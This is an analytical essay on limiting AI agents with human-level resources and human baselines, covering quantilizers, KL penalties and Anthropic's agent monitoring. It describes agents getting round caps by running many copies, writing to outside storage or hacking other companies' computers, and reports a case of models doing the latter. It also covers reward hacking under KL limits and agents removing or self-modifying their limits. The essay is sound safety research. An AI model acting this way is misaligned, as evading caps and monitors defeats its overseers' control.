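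Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest a limit of 10⁷ bits, a hundred million times smaller than the upper estimate for the brain. They took it from Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. They read Turing as saying that this much would be enough to pass. But in the passage they quote, he says he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, and mentions 10⁷ as an amount that engineers could already build. The suggested limit therefore reflects 1950s hardware more than human memory. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also write it as "10Mb", which is easy to misread as 10 megabytes, though 10⁷ bits is only 1.25 megabytes.

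The 10 Gb threshold was chosen because the compressed text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12 Gb, slightly too much to fit, and an AI that stored all of it would have permanent access to far more knowledge than any person. Neither storage limit comes from an experiment on how people decide. The limits on working memory and processing time have a better basis, although the working memory cap depends on how much a chunk can hold.

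The language model behind Centaur has 70 billion parameters. At one bit per parameter, it would need less than a ten-thousandth of the brain estimate, so a limit based on that estimate would hardly restrict models of this size. The suggested limit would rule them all out, since even at one bit per parameter this model would need 7,000 times as much storage. Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that it may be impossible to build a general AI under such tight constraints.

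They decided against a human limit on clock speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a processor can run at two billion cycles per second. But the brain does far more at once, so a processor slowed to about 200 cycles per second might be unable to think at a human pace.

### The same resources, different abilities

Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that limiting the number of operations isn't enough to cap an AI's abilities. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and the brain's methods may not be the most efficient. An AI with a better algorithm could do more with the same number of operations.

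Suppose a program has to find a name in an alphabetical list and may look at only 20 entries. If it reads from the top, it can search a list of 20 names, but within the same limit it can search more than a million by starting in the middle and discarding half of the remaining list after each look.

An agent can also allocate its resources differently than people do. Turing thought people used most of the brain's storage for visual impressions and only a very small fraction for higher thinking. If people devoted 1% of their computation to planning, an agent with the same total could devote nearly all of it to planning, or about 100 times as much.

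Trazzi and Yampolskiy defend their small storage limit by arguing that 10⁷ bits might be enough for general intelligence, because an AI could store information much more concisely than the brain does. If software can be that much more efficient than the brain, a program with the brain's full resources could be far more capable than a person.

A fixed cap also becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year new algorithms need only a third as much computation for the same result. After three years, a program under an unchanged cap could do what would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start. If the new algorithms needed only a sixth as much each year, it would be 216 times as much. To keep the program's ability constant, the developer would have to tighten the cap by the same factor. A developer who planned for a threefold improvement per year but got a sixfold one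 would have a cap eight times too loose after three years.

Progress is hard to measure even with access to a developer's records. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how quickly the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. METR estimated that the models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training computation, and attributed most of it to help from AI.

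These scores don't show how much less computation a given ability now requires, since growth in training computation could also have contributed to the progress. But if the pace of efficiency gains also doubled, a threefold improvement per year would become ninefold. A developer following a schedule set a year earlier for tightening the cap would quickly fall behind.

The proposed cap on operations also applies only while the AI is running. The developer could still use any amount of computation to train it, which would weaken the cap just as extra practice weakens a limit on planning steps.

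### Thirty thousand agents at once

Trazzi and Yampolskiy use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three ways an artificial intellect could surpass people, which are thinking faster, thinking better, and consisting of many smaller intellects working together. Limits on one agent's hardware restrict how fast it thinks. Restricting how well it thinks would need separate limits on its software, and the developer can get around a cap on each agent by running more agents.

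According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents had been doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Even if each had been limited to 10¹⁷ operations per second, together they could have performed 3 × 10²¹ operations per second.

A limit on speed would have had even less effect. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those 30,000 agents made all of them, each averaged about 45 decisions per hour, far fewer than a person playing StarCraft, so a cap at human speed might not have slowed them much. Together, though, they made more than 370 decisions per second, and people have trouble keeping up with that much work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck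 at Anthropic.

Adding agents doesn't always increase ability proportionally. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. Nine agents could finish it in 20 hours, but even 30,000 would need at least 10. Also, many of Anthropic's agents were presumably working on unrelated tasks.

For work that divides easily, though, a cap on each agent gives little protection. A random password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities. An agent limited to one guess per second would need about 3,300 years on average to find it, but 30,000 agents sharing the work would need about 40 days. Locking the account after ten wrong guesses would stop the whole group as easily as a single agent, because the lock limits the total number of guesses. The lock would also work without anyone measuring how fast people guess.

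### Notes, tools and other people's computers

An agent with little memory of its own can make up for it by writing things down. A person who can hold only a few items in mind can add a thousand numbers on paper, because at each step she needs only the running total and the next number. More generally, a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, needs only a small, fixed set of internal states to carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, if it has enough time and an unlimited tape to write on.

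Trazzi and Yampolskiy adapt a model of human computation with one tape for short-term memory and another for long-term memory, and they cap both. But their cap would have to cover every file, database and online service the agent can write to. The agent's ability to read outside sources also undermines their argument about Wikipedia, because an agent with a web connection can consult the encyclopedia without storing any of it.

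They recognise part of this problem and assume that other software limits will prevent the AI from buying computing power online or changing its own hardware. The cap would depend heavily on those limits. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an agent can get into other people's computers, a cap on its own machine may not limit the resources it can use.

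### Would human biases make an agent safer?

The 2018 paper lists 14 human biases that might make an AGI safer. One is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect it to stop the AI from successfully planning a takeover. But an agent that underestimates difficulties might be more willing to attempt a harmful scheme, and a failed attempt can still do damage. The bias would also make the agent worse at its legitimate work.

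Other biases help only if the agent starts out with good aims. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is supposed to strengthen the agent's belief that it should help people, but it would strengthen the opposite belief just as well. Authority bias is supposed to make the agent prefer conventional values, but it could also make an agent that pays a company's invoices more likely to obey a forged message from the director.

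The spotlight effect is more promising. People tend to overestimate how many others are watching them, and an AI with this bias might behave the same way with or without supervision. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by breaking a rule and loses 100 if somebody notices. It will break the rule if it thinks the chance of being noticed is below 10%. If the true chance is 2% and the bias makes it believe 20%, it will obey.

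However, the bias would have to persist as the agent gained experience. An agent that kept records would find that people noticed about one violation in 50, and could correct its estimate. The developer could get the same obedience without any false belief by raising the real chance of detection to 20%.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggest that error management biases could make an AI less capable while reducing its errors. These biases lead people to prefer the less harmful of two errors even if they make it more often, such as avoiding a stranger who isn't infectious. Suppose an agent screens 100 payments and can't tell which two are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs $1,000 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $10. Blocking everything makes 98 errors that cost $980, while letting everything through makes two errors that cost $2,000. Blocking everything is cheaper but produces far more errors,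 and it would be the wrong policy if each wrongly blocked payment cost $100. A designer who knows the costs can give them to the agent directly instead of copying a bias that evolved for other dangers.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy report no experiment in which copying a bias made an agent safer. They warn that some biases can cause irrational behaviour and need caution, and they left the list out of the 2020 version. Until somebody runs such an experiment, most copied biases seem more likely to increase an agent's errors than to make those errors safe.

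### One layer among several

Resource limits look more useful as one safeguard among several, especially while developers are testing a new system. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose that the system keep a record, which the AI cannot erase, of the processes it runs and how much computation each task uses. Reviewers could then investigate a simple task that used a surprising amount of computation. A delay before each action would give them more time to intervene.

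Anthropic already uses other safeguards. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by the company's agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts per week, of which about 50 reach a person. A cap on the total number of actions across all agents could reduce this load in a way that a human-sized cap on each agent would not.

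Suppose a cap stops half of all harmful attempts and a monitor catches 90% of the rest. Then 5% get through, compared with 10% for the monitor alone. This assumes that the monitor works as well on attempts that get past the cap as on attempts in general. But an agent that gets around the cap by moving its work to an outside computer may also evade the monitor.

A proposal called Bounded AI would limit what a system can do rather than match its resources to a person's. Its proponents look for systems that are capable enough in one area to be very useful but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe, and that people can interrupt in time. Their example is AlphaFold, which may far exceed human ability at predicting the structure of proteins without being able to plan a takeover. They also judge the whole system, including its tools and monitors, because tools can give a model abilities it lacks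 by itself.

This proposal avoids the weakest step in Trazzi and Yampolskiy's argument because it doesn't infer ability from resources. But developers would need a way to show that the system is weak in the areas that matter. The proposal is also hard to apply where useful and dangerous skills overlap. For example, an agent that can find security flaws to repair them can probably also exploit them.

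Another option is to limit the developer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's view that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. If AI makes researchers more productive, Tadepalli argues, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test their ideas, and some of the credit belongs to that computing power. The argument uses a model in which

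software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this model, labour includes work by people and AI. Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and R&D compute doubles it. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below half and concludes that this favours restricting R&D compute. Halving that compute while labour stays the same would slow progress by 27%. That figure depends on the assumed exponents, but the restriction would cover all of a company's research agents, however many it ran.

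### Who would keep the limits in place?

More memory and computation help with almost any goal, so a capable agent could have a reason to remove its limits even if nobody had trained it to want resources. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest a built-in rule against the agent rewriting its own code, or encrypting the code to make changes harder. They also argue that an agent of at most human intelligence couldn't manipulate people into changing the code, because that would take superhuman persuasion. But ordinary people regularly persuade each other to break security rules. The argument also assumes that the resource limits have kept the agent at a human level, which is what the limits are meant to do.

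A developer gains by loosening the limits on its agents a little while its competitors keep theirs, like the designers who could each add a state to an automaton in the prisoner's dilemma. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. METR gathered these estimates through informal polls and interviews, so they are weak evidence of the true gain, but they do suggest how much those employees think they would lose if Anthropic held its agents to human speed.

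Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a company had kept to its limits. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. An inspector checking a cap on computation would need to see how efficient the company's algorithms were, and the company would probably be especially reluctant to publish that.

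## What can a limit derived from human data guarantee?

Even if a developer keeps an agent's limits in place, what those limits guarantee depends on what they restrict. A developer who says that human data make an agent trustworthy could be promising any of four things.

| Guarantee | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The agent never exceeds a resource limit | The system counts every use of the resource, and the agent can't bypass the counter |
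| The agent behaves like people | The human baseline is accurate for the situations the agent will meet, and something keeps the agent close to it there |
| The agent's expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of people's | No action is more than that many times as likely as under the true baseline, and an action does the same harm whoever takes it |
| The agent is safe | That multiple of human harm is acceptable across everything the agent will do, including in new situations, and the limit stays in place |

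An engineer can often establish a resource limit by inspecting the system, but an agent with a better method can do more within the same limit. Similarity to people is also weak protection against rare harms, so limiting harm requires a different kind of rule. Suppose the probability of anything the agent might do is within one percentage point of the human probability. The two would look nearly identical in most tests, but an act of sabotage that people commit once in 1,000 cases could happen 11 times in 1,000.

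### Choosing from the best tenth

The clearest result of this kind comes from Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains her proposal for an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a baseline distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, *q*. If the baseline is what people would do, the agent compromises between imitating people and maximising utility. MIRI describes the quantilizer as a way of making satisficing precise.

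Suppose a company wants an agent to handle overdue invoices and save money. It has records of what its clerks do.

| Action | Money saved | Clerks | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a complaint about the goods | $900 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Negotiate a discount | $500 | 9.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Ask for more time | $200 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Pay in full | $0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

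The quantilizer saves $504 on average, compared with $170 for the clerks. It cheats suppliers in 1% of cases, while a maximiser cheats every time.

To derive the general bound, write D(a) for the probability of an action under the human baseline and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. (Here *q* is a fraction, not the default policy of the KL formula.) The quantilizer keeps the best actions until their baseline probabilities add up to *q*, taking only part of the last one if necessary. It then divides these probabilities by *q* so that they add up to one. For every action, therefore,

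Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now give each action a cost c(a) that is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. If we count a harm as a cost of 1 and everything else as 0, a harm with a probability of 0.001 under the baseline has a probability of at most 0.01 under the quantilizer when *q* = 0.1. The invoice agent reaches this maximum because the harmful action, inventing a complaint, also saves the most money. If it had saved nothing, the agent would never have done it.

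The method's main attraction is that the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better trade-off between expected utility and harm when the designer knows only a limit on the baseline's expected harm. A strategy that makes some action 20 times as likely as people do could have 20 times the baseline's expected harm, because all the harm might come from that action. Among strategies that make no action more than ten times as likely as people do, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has the highest expected utility.

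### When the bound fails

The bound requires a measure of harm that is never negative, so hidden benefits can't offset hidden harms. Suppose 99% of what clerks do has an unrecorded benefit of 1, such as goodwill, and the other 1% does unrecorded harm of 99. The clerks' expected net harm is then zero. If the bound applied to net harm, it would limit a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 to ten times that, which is also zero. But the quantilizer could take the harmful action 10% of the time, for an expected net harm of 9.

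*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the strategy with the best guarantee depends on how far the stated reward can differ from an action's true value. Quantilizing is best if the reward can overestimate the value by any amount but underestimate it only by a limited amount. If only the underestimate can be unlimited, either pure imitation or pure maximising has the better guarantee. If both can be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests treating a fully general, autonomous task as having unlimited error in both directions, because its actions can have complicated later effects. The theoretical support for quantilizers is therefore weakest for general, autonomous agents, which are the ones people worry about most.

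Carey also tested the method with human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to stay up and move. Agents trained to maximise the flawed rewards did badly at all three real tasks, and the quantilizers beat them. But pure imitation did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the theorem applied.

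Carey points out that the programs had samples of human play, not the baseline itself, and only approximated a quantilizer. The samples were also small. Pinball had 380 recorded games, so the best 1% would be about four.

### Twenty choices in a row

The bound covers a single choice, and it can weaken quickly if an agent quantilizes again at every step. Suppose each invoice takes 20 steps and the agent uses *q* = 0.5, so it discards only the worse half of what clerks do. The agent can be up to twice as likely as a clerk to take any given step, and up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to take a particular sequence of 20 steps. If clerks would commit a particular 20-step fraud once in ten million cases, the agent might commit it in about one case in ten.

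This is the worst case, in which the harm requires the whole sequence. If each step does separate harm and doesn't affect later steps, the expected total only doubles. But the schemes that safety researchers worry about tend to need many steps, and MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

A designer could keep the overall factor at 10 by using *q* = 0.89 at each of the 20 steps, but then the agent could discard only the worst 11% of options each time and would hardly improve on the clerks. The agent could instead quantilize over complete plans, which keeps the factor at 1/*q* for a plan of any length. The designer would then need to know how often people carry out each one, and records seldom contain the same long plan twice.

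### What a KL limit permits

Developers more often use a KL limit to keep an agent near a baseline, as in AlphaStar and Diplodocus. They train many language models similarly, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards the language model for answers that a reward model predicts people will prefer, and penalizes it for KL divergence from its earlier policy.

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between the agent's probabilities and the baseline's. KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so a few of them can be enormous. Suppose an agent raises a harmful action from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 and scales everything else down to make room. The divergence is

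0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits

and the harm is now 500 times as likely. With the same 4 bits, an agent could raise an action from one chance in a billion to about 15%.

In the invoice example, the quantilizer's policy differs from the clerks' by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. An agent allowed to differ from the clerks by the same 3.3 bits in whatever way saves the most money will invent a complaint 29% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer. The agent saves only slightly more on average, $562 instead of $504.

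The KL formula also gives no protection when a harmful action and a good one are equally common. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, shows that if two outputs are equally likely under the default policy, only the reward determines which one the trained model prefers, even when the reward ranks them wrongly.

A stricter limit reduces the risk, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it also keeps the agent's performance close to the default policy's. If the default policy performs poorly, the designer has to choose between an agent that also performs poorly and one that has room to exploit errors in its reward.

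Some developers periodically reset the default policy to the agent's latest policy, which loosens the limit further. Each round of training multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(βU), so *k* rounds should produce the same policy as a single round with a penalty *k* times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this argument and found reward-model scores that roughly agreed with it. The answers also scored higher on the true reward than those from a single round, so resets can be useful. But a small divergence from a recently reset default is not evidence that the agent still behaves much like people do.

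### Staying close to an imitation

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows the true human baseline. In practice, the baseline is usually a model that has learned to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that an agent can stay close to a good imitation while its behavior moves arbitrarily far from what people do.

Suppose clerks never delete the payment records. A limited sample of their decisions can't prove this, so even an excellent imitator trained on that sample might give deletion a probability of 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the clerks, because the agent sometimes deletes records and the clerks never do.

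The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analysed an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis about people that a computer program could express, and initially gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs.

1. Take any hypothesis about how people act, and a simple event that hasn't happened yet, such as the first power cut at the office.
2. Add an instruction to the program: after this event, do whatever earns the most reward. This gives a new hypothesis whose program is longer by some number of bits, Δ.
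3. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until the event, so no earlier data can tell them apart. The imitator has to give the new one at least 1/2^Δ as much weight as the original.
4. When the event happens, an agent can start maximising reward at a total price of about Δ bits.

If Δ is 20, 20 bits are enough for an hour or ten years of such behaviour. More human data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

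No computer can run this ideal imitator, so they also tested a real language model, Mixtral. In a simulated conversation, their agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent's policy could diverge from Mixtral's by at most 10 nats over the whole conversation in some runs and 20 in others (about 14 and 29 bits).

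With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student tended to give an empty reply when the teacher was silent, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the allowance. Silence became more frequent when the conversation was longer but the total allowance stayed the same. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged Mixtral's unmodified teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

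With an allowance of 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The agent's behavior had therefore probably moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral's.

Silence is poor teaching rather than a catastrophe. The result also comes from only six training runs, after the researchers discarded a seventh in which the agent had learned too little, and they say the models were too weak to test the theorem directly. But the experiment does show how an agent can incur a single penalty for a lasting change in behaviour.

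The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability from any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about how people act. If three hypotheses put the chance of deleting the records at 0.2%, 0.1% and zero, it uses zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true description of people is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to take an action. An agent within 10 bits of the imitator is then also within 10 bits of people.

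This fixes the imitation but not the weakness of KL limits, since an agent could still use 4 of its bits to raise an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.5. Quantilizing from the pessimistic imitator would avoid both problems in principle, if asking for help does no harm. But Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build the imitator, so nobody has tested it.

### Rare and enormous errors in the reward

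A reward model can be accurate on average and still be a bad thing to maximise. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, training can concentrate an agent's choices in the cases where the reward is much too high. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL limit can contain this. (Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

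They found that the answer depends on how rare the largest errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the reward is always at least 1 point too high, and the chance that it is more than *t* points too high is 1/t². The average error is then 2 points, and an error above a million points happens once in a trillion answers. If the agent instead gives such answers once in 10,000, it raises its average reward by about 200 points and uses only 0.0025 bits. It behaves as before in the other 9,999 answers, so people gain almost nothing.

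Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, while having about the same true utility. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, weakening the KL penalty leads to policies with higher and higher true utility. They add that the independence assumption seems to be false in practice.

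They then examined two open-source reward models, whose rewards mostly looked light-tailed, and searched one of them for answers with very high rewards. If an agent gave the best of these answers 1% of the time, it would gain only about 0.02 points and use 13 nats. They therefore did not observe the failure they describe, though it remains a risk for future reward models. Their proof also shows only that policies with this failure exist, and doesn't establish that training will find them.

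Later work has tried changing either the reward or the limit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) keeps the reward between 0 and 1, which makes an error of a million points impossible. An agent with a loose enough limit could still raise the probability of a harmful action from 0.001 to 0.5 if that action scored 1 and the others scored 0.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) made the reward model err on the low side. Policies trained on it did better without a KL limit than with one, while policies trained on an ordinary reward model still did much better with the limit. This suggests that correcting the reward can sometimes replace keeping the policy close to a baseline, at least for the kinds of answers tested.

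*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large ratios. It proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence stops reward from growing without bound for some heavy-tailed errors, although not for errors as extreme as those in the 1/t² example. The strictest measure in the family limits the largest ratio, as a quantilizer does. In the 1/t² example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could raise the average error from 2 points to at most 20.

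### Agents that modify themselves

A limit on an agent's choices may not last if the agent can change its own decision rule. Everitt and colleagues showed that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing from being able to modify itself. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) then studied self-modifying agents that make slightly worse choices than they could.

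Their agent values later utility less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step's utility counts for 90% of the previous step's. The agent's choices now may cost it up to ε in total discounted utility, compared with the best it could do. Suppose a modification made now will lose an amount δ from step *t* onwards. From today's point of view that loss is only γ^(t−1) · δ, and the agent may accept it if this is no more than ε. The loss at step *t* can therefore be as large as

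min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

where 1/(1−γ) is the most utility that the agent could still earn.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a loss limit of ε = 0.01, the agent can earn at most 10. Its possible loss is 0.01 measured from the first step, just over 1 from step 45, and all 10 from step 67. Because the limit applies only to loss measured from the first step, the agent can stay within it and still leave the people who depend on it at step 67 with nothing.

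Mistaken knowledge doesn't compound in this way. If an agent maximises perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01, it can lose up to 0.2 with the same discount factor, and the possible loss is no larger at step 67 than at the start. Such an agent has no reason to accept a change that looks worse by its own standards. This is a problem for attempts to make agents safer by making them choose less precisely, because the effects of imprecise choice can compound.

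The result depends on several assumptions.

- The agent can change itself in any way at any time.
- Its utility neither rewards nor penalises modification, and modifying itself has no direct effect on the world.
- Nobody can correct the agent's goals, knowledge or behaviour afterwards.
- The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, the agent discounts later steps at a constant rate, and it runs indefinitely.
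- The agent is separate from its environment, so there is a clear difference between changing itself and changing the world.

It is also a worst-case result. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents deteriorate this badly, not that most would, and they ran no experiments. They use a fixed limit on the size of the error. They leave for future work the information-theoretic model of Ortega and colleagues, in which large errors are possible but less likely. An agent with a human value of β might deteriorate more slowly or not at all. The assumption that nobody can step in is probably the easiest for a developer to change, for example by requiring a person to approve every modification.

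### What the records leave out

Even a quantilizer that never modifies itself needs an accurate baseline, and ordinary records contain little information about rare harms. Suppose researchers watch clerks make 10,000 independent decisions and see no fraud. With 95% confidence, they can conclude only that the clerks' rate of fraud is below about 3 in 10,000. At *q* = 0.1, the agent's rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show that the agent's rate is below one in a million, the researchers would need to watch clerks make about 30 million decisions and see no fraud.

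These figures also assume that every decision comes from the same unchanging policy. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) similarly bases its guarantees for agents that learn from demonstrations on independent samples from one fixed expert. Real clerks learn, get tired and copy each other, so 10,000 of their decisions contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. The paper's guarantees also need a minimum probability for actions, to keep the KL divergence bounded. If a designer gives every action such a minimum, actions that no clerk has ever taken get some probability, and an agent can then make them more likely.

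The records contain no direct evidence of how people would behave in a situation that no clerk has faced. The designer has to assume that people would behave in it much as they do elsewhere, and the bound on harm is only as reliable as that assumption. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes favorably how quantilizing avoids having to trust every individual action, but it leaves open where a trusted distribution of actions would come from.

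People also do harm, and an agent may act far more often than they do. A clerk who handles 50 invoices a week and wrongly refuses one in 1,000 makes about one mistake every five months. An agent with the same error rate that handles 100,000 invoices a week would make 100 mistakes a week, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could make 1,000. The theorem's bound would still hold, because it limits expected harm per invoice to ten times the clerk's.

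The same action can also do more harm when agents take it. A clerk who opens a customer's file to check an address does no damage, but 30,000 agents opening files at the same moment might bring down the database. Taylor's proof assigns an action the same harm whether a clerk or an agent takes it, so its bound doesn't cover this extra harm. The clerks' records also reflect their fear of dismissal or prosecution, and nobody has recorded what they would do without it.
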